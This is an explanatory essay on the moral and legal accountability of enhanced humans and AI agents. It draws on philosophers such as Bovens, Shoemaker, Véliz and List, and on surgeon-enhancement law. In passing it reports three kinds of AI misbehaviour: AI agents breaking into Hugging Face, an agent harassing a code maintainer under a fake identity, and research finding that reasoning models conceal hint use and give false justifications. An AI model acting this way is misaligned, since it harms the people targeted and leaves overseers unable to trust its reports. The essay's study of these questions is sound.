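# Moral and legal accountability of enhanced and artificial agents for harm to sentient beings

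## What accountability for harm requires

An agent is accountable when it must explain its conduct to someone entitled to ask and may have to bear consequences for it. A driver who hits a cyclist, for example, has to explain what happened to the cyclist and perhaps to a court, and may have to pay damages or go to prison. It is less clear whether enhanced and artificial agents can be accountable in this way. An enhanced agent is a human whose mental or physical capacities have risen above the normal range through drugs, genes, implants or other technology. An artificial agent is a software or robotic system that pursues goals and acts with little step-by-step human direction. Both could harm humans, animals and any other beings that can suffer. The question is already practical for artificial agents. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* recounts that in July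 2026 agents belonging to the AI company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, surprising the people who had built them.

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I required every property holder in England to render a count of their possessions, which royal agents listed in the Domesday Books. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, starts with this episode and observes that the roles have since reversed, with citizens now demanding accounts from those who govern them. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, finds an early case of this reversal in the Magna Carta of 1215. Under Clause 61, the barons elected twenty-five from among themselves. If the king or his officials wronged anyone or broke the charter, four of the twenty-five could bring him the complaint and demand redress. If he gave none, the barons could enforce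 the charter "with all their might", which Kun takes to mean military force.

### The five parts of the relation

Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, wrote his definition of accountability for the officials and agencies of the European Union. Writers on AI have since adopted it, among them Kun and Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*. Under this definition, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum is the person or body entitled to demand the account and, usually, to impose the consequences, such as a court, a regulator, a parliament or sometimes the injured person.

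The definition is deliberately narrow. A company that publishes its safety records is transparent but not yet accountable, because nobody in particular has to scrutinise the records and the company need not reply to anyone. Control is also broader than accountability, since someone can give an agent orders or switch it off without ever asking it to justify anything.

Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Bovens includes them, arguing that the possibility of a sanction, even if no one ever imposes it, distinguishes being called to account from volunteering information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because the effect may be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and may come from a body other than the one that asked the questions. For example, ombudsmen in many countries can only expose problems and make recommendations,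 leaving parliament to put pressure on the minister.

Accountability for harm needs two further parts, a standard and a victim, which Bovens leaves in the background. Judgement presupposes a standard, so *Accountability in artificial intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) lists standards among the seven features of accountability, alongside the agent and the forum. The philosopher Gary Watson, quoted in *Holding others responsible*, describes responsibility as a three-place relation in which someone is responsible *to others* *for something*. For harm, these "others" are often both the victim and a separate body that demands an explanation. A murdered man or an injured dog cannot demand one, so a court or an inspector must.

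Accountability for harm requires five things: an agent, a victim to whom the agent owed something, a standard for the agent's conduct, a forum, and a consequence. In Clause 61 of Magna Carta, the king is the agent, anyone he wrongs is the victim, the charter sets the standard, the barons are the forum, and armed force is the consequence.

Writers agree less about what the arrangement is for. Kun holds that reward and punishment are only tools for steering agents towards better future conduct. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) likewise puts learning and trust above blame. Many moral philosophers would object that a wrongdoer can deserve a consequence whether or not it improves anyone.

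### Who is fit to answer

Bovens's definition describes what the forum does but gives little detail about what sort of being can be the agent. Nguyen and colleagues compare the agent's role to a company directorship. They point out that expertise alone doesn't make someone a director, because the position exists only through an institution's rules, but that institutions give it to those they expect to be able to perform the role. An account of the abilities themselves has to come from moral philosophy, which has mostly studied blame between persons.

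The central ability is answerability, the part of accountability that involves giving one's reasons and having others judge them. The philosopher of law Antony Duff explains how it works in *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009). Suppose a driver damages a parked car. The owner should ask for an explanation before blaming the driver, and can criticise a driver who walks off without giving one. The driver may reply that a child ran into the road, which would justify the swerve, or that the steering failed despite careful maintenance, which would excuse it. Either reply admits that the driver did the damage but averts blame. A driver who swerved to spare a snail has also answered, but with a poor reason, so the owner may now blame the driver. Duff calls this later stage liability, though lawyers more often use that word for a legal duty to pay for harm or undergo a penalty for it. A driver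 knocked unconscious by an unforeseeable fit has nothing to justify or excuse, because driving into the car was not something the driver did.

Being able to give reasons may not be enough for accountability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* sets out Watson's distinction between two "faces" of responsibility. Conduct is *attributable* to people when it comes from their own values and so shows what they stand for. Holding people *accountable* means demanding certain conduct of them and responding adversely when they fall short. That response has to be fair, so accountability may carry conditions that attributability does not. In an example invented by the philosopher Susan Wolf, JoJo, the son of a sadistic dictator, grows up to rule as his father did and wants to be exactly the man he is. His cruelty is his own, but his upbringing has left him unable to see that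 it is wrong, and Wolf thinks it may therefore be unfair to hold him responsible for it. He lacks moral competence, the ability to recognise and respond to moral considerations. Other philosophers reject moral competence as a condition and hold that people can be blamed for cruelty that expresses their judgements, wherever those judgements came from.

David Shoemaker distinguishes three kinds of responsibility in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) and a later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*. Talbert (2016) describes them in a review of the later book. Attributability concerns character, and the fitting responses to it are admiration and disdain. Answerability concerns judgement, and requires an agent that can say why it did a thing rather than not do it. Accountability, which Shoemaker uses in a narrower sense than Bovens, concerns regard for others. Its typical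 response is a kind of anger that demands that wrongdoers take in what they have done to someone, so it suits only an agent capable of empathy. An agent can have some of these abilities without the others. On Shoemaker's view, psychopaths are fit objects of disdain for their cruelty but not of this anger. An adult with a mild intellectual disability may judge poorly and still be able to feel what she has done.

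Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, replies that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. Being responsible for something means being open, in principle, to a demand to justify it. A man is not responsible for his height, for example, because nobody can sensibly demand that he justify it. Smith considers what Shoemaker calls accountability to be answerability in cases where the agent has broken an obligation to somebody.

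Smith's view is simpler than Shoemaker's and closer to Bovens's, which rests mainly on the duty to explain. Shoemaker's is more useful for unfamiliar agents, because it allows for a being that weighs reasons competently but can feel nothing of what its victim felt. However, his demand for empathy may be too strict. Talbert points out that people are angry at the dead, and at hardened criminals from whom they expect no acknowledgement, and that this anger still looks like blame.

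### Cause, status, liability and personhood

Causal responsibility is one of several ideas that are easily confused with accountability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* gives the example of a faulty gasket that is responsible for a car's breaking down. A tree that falls on a walker is responsible for the injury in the same sense, but no one would ask it to give reasons, as they might ask the landowner.

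An infant has moral status, meaning that its interests count for its own sake and others wrong it if they hurt it. But it is not yet a moral agent, a being that can act rightly or wrongly and that others can fairly blame, so it owes no one an explanation if it hurts its sister. The same encyclopedia suggests that moral agency probably comes in degrees, so some animals might have a little of it.

A person or company that did nothing wrong can be legally liable for a harm without deserving blame for it. If a delivery driver carelessly runs into a pedestrian while at work, the employer will generally have to compensate the pedestrian, even if it chose and trained the driver well. The employer is liable because it is the driver's principal, the person or company on whose behalf the driver acts.

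A company is a legal person, which means that the law treats it as able to hold rights or duties in its own name. It can own a warehouse, sign a lease and pay a fine. Legal personhood does not settle whether a company is a moral agent, a difficulty expressed in the well-known phrase that it has "no soul to damn, no body to kick". Legal personhood is still convenient because, as Bovens notes, a court that can proceed against the organisation need not work out which of its many officials did what.

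### Where law and morality part

Moral and legal accountability overlap on murder and much else, but each covers conduct that the other does not. Duff gives examples from English law. A guest who carelessly knocks over and breaks a valuable vase is to blame, but does not commit criminal damage, which requires intention or recklessness. Conversely, a 1964 statute made it an offence to possess certain drugs, even for a person who reasonably believed that the powder was baking powder. This is strict liability, which does not depend on proof of fault. An older offence, being "found drunk in any highway", applies even to a person whom police officers have carried there.

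There are reasons for these divergences. Knowledge is much harder to prove than possession. If prosecutors must always prove knowledge, trials take longer, more guilty defendants go free and the law deters less. Duff thinks this is a poor justification for convicting blameless people, because a conviction condemns as well as punishes. The severity of conviction is also a reason for the criminal law to leave some real faults, such as the guest's carelessness, to private reproach or a claim for compensation.

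Theorists disagree over how far the gap should close. H.L.A. Hart thought that the law exists to give reasons for socially responsible behavior to people who are able to choose, and that it should not measure wickedness. Michael Moore holds that the law should follow moral responsibility, which would make strict liability illegitimate. Arthur Ripstein points out that someone bears the loss when an accident happens, and that leaving it with the victim is also a decision.

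The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, which replaced the statute of 1964, takes a middle course. The prosecution must prove possession, but the accused can escape conviction by proving that they neither knew nor had reason to suspect what the substance was. Duff says such rules make answerability strict while liability still depends on fault. He argues that this is close to everyday morality, where anyone who breaks a vase owes an explanation, even if it was a pure accident.

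The gap between moral and legal accountability matters a good deal for unfamiliar agents. A legislature can impose liability for a machine's conduct without deciding whether the machine is a moral agent. Even a sound moral judgment against an agent does not guarantee that any court can act on it.

### The beings in question

A sentient being can have good or bad experiences, such as pleasure or pain. Sentience does not require language or an understanding of right and wrong, so a pig is very probably sentient even though it cannot be held accountable for its actions. Conversely, an artificial agent might be able to state and compare reasons without having any experiences.

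Artificial agents in the sense used here already exist. Older AI systems, such as a program that sorts loan applications, carry out a fixed task. Nguyen and colleagues reserve the term "agentic" for systems that adapt, pursue open-ended goals over long periods and need minimal human intervention, often using a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text) to reason. One example is OpenClaw, open-source software that carries out long chains of tasks by itself. Calling such a system an agent does not imply that it is conscious or can be blamed. An artificial agent known to be sentient remains hypothetical, as does a lasting population of agents that earn their own money and build more agents with nobody in charge, which Harvard Magazine asks its readers to imagine.

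Enhanced agents also exist, in modest forms. Some healthy people take prescription stimulants to stay alert, and some athletes take drugs that help their blood carry more oxygen. Most implants, including those that let paralysed patients move a cursor, restore a lost function without raising anyone above the normal range. No one has yet produced a human being with far greater intelligence or moral insight than everyone else alive. An enhanced being with a higher moral status than ordinary persons, which philosophers call a post-person, is even more speculative.

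### Five questions

Whether such agents can be accountable depends on five questions. The first is whether the agent can answer for its actions, which means acting for reasons, giving them honestly and understanding why someone might reject them. For an enhanced human, the more likely worry is whether ordinary people could follow and judge the answer. The second is whether something is owed to the victim, so that the harm is a wrong done to that being and not merely a bad event. This question already arises for animals and may come to arise for digital minds.

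Accountability for harm requires that someone can identify the culprit. In one incident that Nguyen and colleagues examine, an OpenClaw agent publicly attacked the maintainer of an open-source project who had rejected its proposed code. The agent used an invented human identity, and the person running it could not be identified. A consequence must also matter to the agent. Nguyen and colleagues remark that AI systems cannot be sued, imprisoned or made to feel remorse. A legislature could allow lawsuits against a machine, but it could not make the machine feel remorse. Finally, someone must have the power to impose the consequence, as the barons who confronted King John in 1215 did because they had soldiers. Kun suspects that AI may become powerful enough to evade attempts to hold it to account, and a sufficiently enhanced human might do the same.

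## Whether an artificial agent can be morally accountable

The main argument against holding machines morally accountable is that an accountable agent must understand moral reasons, that this understanding requires experiences such as pain and pleasure, and that present machines have no experiences. If these premises are true, no present machine is morally accountable for injuring someone. Hardly anyone denies that a moral agent must respond to moral reasons in some way, though philosophers disagree about how much understanding blame requires in cases like that of JoJo, a dictator's son raised to share his father's cruel values. Most of the dispute is about whether understanding moral reasons requires experience.

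### Why experience might be necessary

The philosopher Kenneth Himma counts people and dogs as agents because they perform acts, but not trees, which grow leaves without performing any. On his account, a moral agent must also choose its acts freely and know right from wrong. A person cannot choose freely after someone else injects them with a drug that causes uncontrollable rage. Knowing right from wrong involves having concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasping basic principles such as the one against hurting people without good cause, noticing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it to plain cases, such as seeing that the rule against murder forbids setting fire to a person.

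None of these conditions explicitly requires consciousness, but Himma thinks they all presuppose it. He argues that praise, blame and punishment are rational responses only to a being that can feel such things as pride and shame. This argument is better support for the claim that blame requires consciousness than for the claim that understanding does. Scolding something that cannot feel ashamed may be useless, but that does not show that it didn't know what it was doing.

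In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) tries to connect understanding with feeling. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves like one but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity, keep promises and sometimes betray its friends, all without sympathy or guilt. Véliz denies that it would be a moral agent. If a woman told a zombie that it was standing on her foot and hurting her, it would step off, but Véliz doubts that her pain would be its reason for moving, since it has never felt pain. Similarly, a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping follows an instruction without knowing what aching arms feel like or wanting to relieve them.

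Véliz does not require an agent to have felt every kind of pain. People who have never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour, because they know what pain is like. An agent that feels nothing does not know even that, and its "values" are only a list of items with numerical weights. Véliz bases this on David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally and that some feeling must do so.

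On this account, existing algorithms resemble moral zombies only in a limited way, because they match people at particular tasks, such as choosing job candidates, but not across the whole of life. Some of the contrasts Véliz drew in 2021 are now out of date. She wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it differently, but users of today's language models often change the models' answers by offering arguments. Véliz could reply that an argument can change a model's output without anything mattering to the model. That may be right, but her case then rests almost entirely on algorithms' lack of feeling, since she can no longer point to the rigidity of programs.

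Nobody can prove that machines feel nothing, as Véliz admits. She cannot prove it of rocks either, and she puts the burden of proof on those who think algorithms are sentient. She suspects that feeling may require a living body, with a heart that beats faster in excitement and skin that sweats in fear. The philosopher Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, also concludes that existing systems are not conscious, but he relies on theories in neuroscience that tie consciousness to highly integrated information processing with massive internal feedback, as in the mammalian cortex. He finds nothing like this in conventional computers. These theories are disputed, so the premise that present machines have no experiences is probable at best.

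### Agency without a mind

In a 2004 article that Véliz criticises, Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders argue for a "mind-less morality", in which an artificial agent can be a moral agent without having mental states. They define an artificial agent as one that interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside prompt, and can adapt the rules by which it acts. It is a moral agent if its actions cause moral good or evil. In their view, an agent is accountable for a harm if it is the source, but responsible only if it also had the right intentional states, such as meaning to cause the harm. A trading program that wiped out people's savings might therefore be accountable for the loss without being blameworthy.

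Véliz objects to this separation because calling someone a moral agent already means treating them as a fitting target of praise or blame. She adds that independence from human help is not enough for moral agency, since tornadoes have it too. Floridi and Sanders could answer that a tornado does not adapt its own rules. But their "accountability" is still much weaker than the relation Bovens defined, because it includes no duty to explain anything to anyone. It does have a practical use, since engineers can trace a harm to a program and then correct or remove it without first settling whether the program has a mind.

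*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* objects to Floridi and Sanders from the perspective of someone who can see how the machine works inside. Its example is an agent controlled by a table of rules. Users see only the agent's behavior, so it may look to them much like a person making decisions, but the designer can see the table. If the agent cannot modify the table, it is not a moral agent, and the designer is fully responsible for what it does. The case is harder if the agent can rewrite the whole table.

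### The comparison with companies

List requires more than Floridi and Sanders do. His model is the group agent, an organised body such as a company or state that pursues its own goals. He starts with an undemanding definition of an intentional agent as one that has states representing how things are, states representing how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. A person who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and goes to fetch it meets this definition, as do many animals, companies and robots.

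Being an intentional agent does not make something responsible, and neither does the lack of anyone else to hold responsible. List therefore sets three conditions for being fit to be held responsible, which he treats as necessary and jointly sufficient:

- **Moral agency:** the agent can judge what is right and wrong and respond appropriately to those judgements.
- **Knowledge:** it has the information it needs to judge its options, or reasonable access to it.
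- **Control:** it has the control required to choose between those options.

A well-run company can meet all three. Suppose a chemicals firm is deciding whether to tip untreated waste into a river. Its committees can compare the saving with the damage under a written policy on harm, and outsiders can challenge the decision. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls such a body "conversable", meaning that people can put moral reasons to it and get reasons back, which is close to answerability.

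List sees no reason in principle why an electronic system could not meet the same conditions, although he thinks early AI systems fall far short of them. In *Artificial agents among us*, Laukyte (2017) argues that a machine making a moral judgement between several claimants to the same resource would have to recognise that refusing a claimant may do harm, compare what each deserves, and share the resource out fairly. Laukyte holds that people can judge whether the machine does this from its behaviour, treating it as if it had intentions, without deciding what goes on inside it.

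Engineers could try to build this capacity by writing moral constraints into the system, or by training it on a large set of human decisions, such as thousands of traffic situations paired with the right response in each. List expects written rules to be easier to check but very hard to formulate, and trained judgement to be closer to human judgement but harder to verify. Véliz doubts that a machine following instructions would ever follow morality itself. A robot programmed never to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children. The programmers could add an exception for vaccines, but the robot would soon meet another case they had not foreseen. This objection applies more strongly to written rules than to training, because a trained system can pick up exceptions that nobody listed.

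Training a machine to respond to moral reasons may not make it accountable. In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) argues that a machine can respond to moral reasons by deferring to human moral judgement, but that a machine which depends on such deference is not responsible for the result. Similarly, a clerk can copy out a judge's excellent rulings without judging any of the cases.

### A company, a psychopath and an unfeeling machine

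Companies are the best counterexample to the claim that only conscious beings can be accountable. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, points out that when a company dumps raw sewage in a river, people blame the company and boycott its products. Nobody thinks the company has experiences. If this blame makes sense, its target need not be conscious.

Véliz could answer that a company contains plenty of conscious beings. Stephanie Collins, whose work Courtenage discusses, similarly thinks a responsible agent must have a conscious sense of "I will do wrong", which machines lack but a company can have through its members. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä go further and deny moral responsibility to both robots and groups. List accepts that a company may respond to reasons only because its members do, but he replies that it matters only whether the company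 has this capacity, not where the capacity comes from. But if moral understanding requires feeling, the source does matter, because a company can rely on the feelings of its staff and a machine cannot. The example of companies shows that an accountable agent need not be conscious itself, but it leaves open whether an agent could be accountable with no conscious being inside it.

Psychopaths feel pain and may be highly intelligent, yet they have little or no remorse or sympathy. Véliz uses them to show that intelligence does not produce moral agency. A psychopath can report what other people consider wrong without having any conviction about it, so she agrees with philosophers who deny that psychopaths are full moral agents. She answers the objection that psychopaths are sentient by saying that sentience is necessary for moral agency, because it makes guilt and compassion possible, but is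 not sufficient. She also cites research in which psychopaths with a higher tolerance for pain tended to be more callous, and suggests that feeling less pain may contribute to caring less about other people's pain. This correlation does not show that insensitivity to pain causes callousness.

Véliz's reply is consistent, but it changes the argument. If a psychopath fails as a moral agent, he fails because he lacks concern for other people, and the ability to suffer does not give him that concern. Defenders of machine accountability can then ask whether concern has to be a feeling. They might say that an agent shows concern if it reliably gives weight to others' interests, seeks out information about them and accepts losses to protect them. Véliz would call this an imitation of concern. The example of the psychopath does not settle whether an agent could care about others without feeling concern,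 because a psychopath does neither.

Suppose a hospital lets a machine that feels nothing assign its last intensive-care bed. The machine explains correctly why one patient's claim is stronger, acknowledges what the other patient loses, and changes its decision when a doctor points out something it overlooked. James Moor's widely used classification of ethical machines leaves room for such a system. His "explicit ethical agents" can identify moral problems and work out solutions, while only "full" ethical agents also have consciousness and free will. Véliz argues that the two categories are really one, because nothing without feeling could be an explicit ethical agent. But the machine meets List's conditions if it really acts on the reasons it states and controls its choice.

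Gudmunsen also argues that consciousness cannot be a condition of moral agency, because people competently recognise moral agents without knowing who is conscious. Critics reply that we know other humans are conscious, and that a concept may have conditions that are hard to check. Gudmunsen therefore limits his claim to non-humans, whose consciousness is much harder to establish. Even so, the argument mainly concerns how people use the concept rather than what moral agency requires. People competently identified gold for thousands of years without knowing about atomic numbers, but they sometimes mistook other things for gold.

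The hospital machine might be accountable in part. Daniel Tigard, in *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021), draws on recent theories of responsibility to argue that people can hold machines responsible in some ways but not others. Shoemaker's threefold division suggests where the line might fall. The machine can explain why it chose one patient over the other and can revise its judgement, so it may be answerable. It cannot take in what the losing patient's family feels, so it is not a suitable target for anger that demands this capacity. The family could get an accurate explanation and a corrected decision from the machine, but they would have to look to the hospital for remorse.

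Carissa Véliz thinks that even partly recognising machines as accountable would be dangerous. If people praise and blame algorithms, those who designed, commissioned and deployed them may escape attention and take less care. Christian List argues, however, that recognising a company as responsible does not excuse its directors, and that the same should hold for the people who design, authorise or operate a machine. His argument depends on courts and regulators pursuing those people, but whether they do so is a separate question from whether the machine can be accountable.

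### Whether a designed agent's values are its own

Courtenage accepts that responsibility does not require consciousness, but thinks that machines fail the control condition because their designers chose their goals. He imagines a case in which X wants Y to hurt Z. If X merely blocks every option except those that hurt Z, Y may still be responsible, because hurting Z may be what Y wants. It is different if X secretly alters Y's mind so that Y cannot conceive of doing anything else. Y then acts on his own desires, but X put them there. The philosopher Robert Kane calls this covert nonconstraining control.

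Courtenage argues that a machine's design fixes what it seeks and how it ranks its options. A system designed to sort faces into possible liars and honest people cannot decide to sort them into faces it likes and faces it dislikes. Adding randomness does not change this, because the machine uses it only as its design requires, whereas a person who rolls dice to make a decision has chosen to rely on them. Letting the machine rewrite its own code does not help either, since it will judge each change by standards that came from the original design. The objection does not apply to companies, because their members bring in values from outside. For example, a board can adopt an environmental policy that the company's founders never thought of.

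The objection draws on a long debate about manipulated people, which Gudmunsen reviews. In Alfred Mele's example, Ann is a philosopher who loves hard work, and her colleague Beth prefers a more varied life. Their dean hires scientists who secretly rewrite Beth's values to match Ann's. Beth now endorses those values as fully as Ann does. Many people think Ann is still responsible for how she lives but Beth is not. If so, responsibility depends partly on an agent's history. Harry Frankfurt and Gary Watson disagree. Frankfurt thinks responsibility depends on the sort of person someone is now, however they came to be that way, so a manipulator could create a free agent.

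A machine is more like Ernie, from another of Mele's cases, than like Beth, because it had no earlier values for anyone to override. A being called Diana assembles a zygote atom by atom so that Ernie, the man who grows from it, will rationally decide thirty years later to do exactly what she wants. John Martin Fischer excuses people whose minds someone has tampered with in adulthood, but he considers Ernie responsible because Ernie has never reasoned in any other way. If Fischer is right, Courtenage's comparison with covert manipulation fails for machines, though those who think Ernie is Diana's puppet will find it convincing.

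List offers a more familiar comparison, with parents. They help make their children who they are, but an adult child is a separate agent, and parents do not normally answer for what that adult does. This shows that an agent can have a maker and still be responsible. But parents do not choose their children's values as precisely as Diana chose Ernie's, and developers deliberately try to shape a model's values.

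Gudmunsen argues that an agent does not act autonomously if the causal source of its action is something another agent did. The causal source is the factor with the strongest and most reliable connection to the action. Parents and teachers influence nearly everything an adult does, but they are seldom the causal source of it. Evolution and luck also shape people, but neither is an agent, so neither takes away their autonomy. Most artificial systems fail this test because their designers' choices explain so much of what the systems do. Gudmunsen thinks artificial agents might pass if they evolved in a simulated environment and developed values that no designer chose.

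Courtenage similarly concedes that a robot with a "weak" design might be free enough to be responsible. Engineers would give such a robot only the general goal of making humans happy by being happy itself, and leave it to learn the rest from the people it meets. He does not say how weak the design would have to be.

Language models fall between these cases. Developers train a model on large amounts of human writing and then adjust its behaviour, rather than writing its values line by line. The results sometimes surprise them, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. However, surprise is poor evidence that the values belong to the machine, since a manipulator may also misjudge what a victim will do. The design objection is strongest when a developer deliberately instilled the disposition that led to the harm, and weaker when the disposition was an unintended result of training. Because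 the objection concerns where values come from, it would also apply to a conscious machine.

### Whether models give their real reasons

To answer for an action, an agent must give the reasons it actually acted on. A driver who damages a parked car and falsely claims to have swerved to avoid a child has given a reason, but has not answered for the damage. This is a practical problem with language models, because they readily produce an explanation for anything they do, and that explanation may have little to do with what caused the behavior.

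*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the reasoning that models write out before answering discloses their use of hints. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. If a model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was present, the researchers concluded that it had used the hint, and then checked whether its written reasoning disclosed this. On average, the reasoning did so in 25 per cent of such cases for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1.

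The same researchers also trained a model in settings that rewarded it for choosing a wrong answer that a hint pointed to. The model learned to exploit the hints on more than 99 per cent of questions, but in five of the six settings it mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. Sometimes it wrote a false justification for the wrong answer instead. This is worse for answerability than silence, because anyone reading the justification would be judging reasons that played little part in the choice.

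Models can also misdescribe innocent conduct. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the school method of carrying the one. It had apparently learned that explanation from human writing, but had learned to add in some other way.

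There is some evidence of more genuine self-knowledge. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model while it was running and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. A model's reports about itself can therefore depend on its internal state, but at that rate they are too unreliable to trust. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may be better or worse at explaining themselves.

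People also misreport their motives, sometimes without knowing it, and we still hold them accountable. Courts need not rely on a machine's word alone, just as they do not rely on a defendant's alone. List endorses a proposal by the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka for an "ethical black box", which would continuously record a robot's sensor readings and relevant internal states, much as a flight recorder does for an aircraft. After an accident, investigators could use these records to reconstruct how the robot reached its decision, which would help them detect a false explanation. The records would not justify the decision, however. If the robot could not truthfully justify it, someone else would have to, most likely its principal.

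### If some systems were conscious

Evidence that an artificial system was conscious would refute one premise of the main argument, but consciousness alone would not make the system accountable, just as it does not make infants or dogs accountable. The system would still need moral judgement, knowledge and control, and one could still object that its designers chose its values. The kind of experience would also matter. Véliz allows that a being might be conscious without ever feeling pleasure or pain. Such a being would be no more able than a zombie to understand what it means to hurt someone.

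If the system could suffer, and could also feel shame and concern for others, Himma's and Véliz's main objections would no longer apply. Blame could then affect it as blame affects a person. But it would be difficult to establish that the system had these feelings, because a model that learned from human writing can describe shame fluently whether or not it feels any, and the experiments on models' explanations give little reason to trust such descriptions.

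Consciousness would make a more immediate difference to what people owe the machine. List thinks an agent can be responsible without being conscious, but that it must be conscious, or at least potentially so, to matter for its own sake and to have rights that do not merely serve other people's interests. On his view, a machine could therefore be accountable even if nobody owed it anything. A conscious machine with poor moral judgement, by contrast, might be owed something without being accountable. Véliz says that nobody currently needs an algorithm's permission to modify it or shut it down, because it does not care about its own existence. If developers discovered that one of their systems did care, they would need another justification for doing so without its permission.

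## Whether enhancement changes what a person must answer for

People excuse a four-year-old who starts a fire, or an adult with advanced dementia who hits a nurse, because neither has the mental abilities that a fully responsible agent needs. Nicole Vincent (2009), in *Cognitive Enhancement and Increased Responsibility*, asked whether the same reasoning also works upwards, so that someone who became cleverer by taking a drug would have more to answer for. Her question suggests a short argument:

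1. A person with reduced mental capacities is less responsible for what they do.
2. The link between capacity and responsibility continues above the normal range.
3. Therefore a person with enhanced capacities is more responsible than an ordinary person.

### Whether responsibility keeps rising with ability

Few people dispute the first premise, so the argument depends on the second. Vincent supports it with three cases. Adults expect more of a precocious child and say so when she disappoints them. People who gain an education or professional training often acquire new duties, and others hold them responsible for neglecting them. Finally, the legal scholar Stephen Morse has argued that someone with hypomania, a mild form of mania, may at some stages think more clearly than other people and so be "hyper responsible".

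On the alternative view, a person needs a certain amount of understanding and self-control to be a responsible agent, and any ability beyond that threshold makes no difference. Vincent's cases do little to refute this view. A precocious child is still approaching adult capacity, so she may be more responsible than other children without being more responsible than an adult. A newly qualified doctor has new duties mainly because she has taken on patients. If she leaves medicine, she keeps her knowledge but loses most of those duties. Hypomania is a better example because it may raise some abilities above the normal range, but it can also make people reckless.

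Defenders of a threshold still have to explain why ability matters in particular cases. Suppose two adults walk past a canal in which a child is drowning, and only one can swim. If neither goes in, the swimmer has more to answer for. Both are equally responsible agents, because both can understand reasons and act on them, but the swimmer had an option that the other lacked. A drug that sharpened attention would work like swimming lessons. It would take away a person's excuse that they could not have noticed the danger, without making them a more responsible kind of being. Vincent's conclusion is therefore right about many particular harms, even if her second premise is false as a general claim.

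The argument has stranger results when the enhanced capacity is moral concern. Imagine two landlords who each evict a sick tenant in winter. One has never felt much for anybody. The other is unusually compassionate and understands how cruel the eviction is, but goes ahead because he is afraid of his bank. If responsibility rises with moral capacity, the compassionate landlord is more to blame, and callousness is a partial excuse. Philosophers who think blame depends on what an act shows about someone's concern for others reach the opposite verdict. Vincent's *Responsibility: distinguishing virtue from capacity* partly resolves this by separating the capacity to respond to moral demands from deserving praise as a responsible person, which depends on being willing to respond to them. The compassionate landlord might then be the better man but more to blame for this eviction. The callous landlord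 would still have a partial excuse, unless he had refused a safe drug that could have given him ordinary sympathy.

Enhancement might also change what people expect of those who never had it. *Moral enhancement and those left behind* argues that widespread moral enhancement would raise the standards for praise and blame, making it harder for unenhanced people to avoid deserving blame. This would be especially unfair to anyone who wanted the treatment but could not afford it.

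### The surgeon and the pill

Surgeons and pilots are the usual test case because their mistakes can kill and drugs that keep people awake already exist. One of these drugs is modafinil, a narcolepsy treatment that can also help healthy people who are tired (Goold and Maslen, *Must the surgeon take the pill?*, 2014). In *With cognitive enhancement comes great responsibility?*, Maslen, Santoni de Sio and Faber distinguish the claim that such professionals might have a responsibility to enhance themselves from the claim that they might acquire further responsibilities once they have done so.

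Santoni de Sio, Faulmüller and Vincent (2014) argue in *How cognitive enhancement can change our duties* that courts might one day expect an exhausted surgeon to take a safe and effective enhancement drug if she had to operate in an emergency, with no colleague to replace her and no time for a nap. They note that surgeons had no duty to clean their hands with carbolic acid while it was an unproven laboratory technique, but acquired one once its benefits were clear and it was cheap and easy to get. They admit that washing hands is much less invasive than altering a brain. Their comparison with epilepsy is closer, since people with epilepsy who want to drive may be legally required to take medicines that act on the brain, for the safety of others. They also cite Queensland's health authority, which suggested in 2009 guidance that tired surgeons could take up to 400 mg of caffeine, or five to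 six cups of coffee. The authority favoured caffeine over drugs such as modafinil because it was cheaper and easier to obtain.

The comparison with epilepsy leaves out the hospital's part in causing the danger. A surgeon is often exhausted because her hospital has too few staff, and a duty to take a pill would let the hospital put the physical burden of that shortage on her. Any such duty would be easier to defend in a sudden emergency than as a routine answer to long shifts.

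Goold and Maslen concluded in 2014 that the law of England and Wales imposed no duty on surgeons to enhance themselves, largely because of doubts about how well the drugs worked and how safe they were. They accepted that a better drug might change this in emergencies. In a companion article, *Obliging Surgeons to Enhance*, they add that an injured patient would struggle to prove causation. A claimant in an English civil case must normally show that the defendant's failure more likely than not caused the injury. Suppose that tired surgeons make a certain slip in 4 of every 1,000 operations without the drug and in 3 with it. The drug would then prevent about one in four of these slips, so a patient injured by a tired surgeon who had not taken it could show only a 25 per cent chance that it would have prevented the slip, which is not enough. To win on statistics of this kind, the patient would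 need a drug that more than halved the error rate of tired surgeons.

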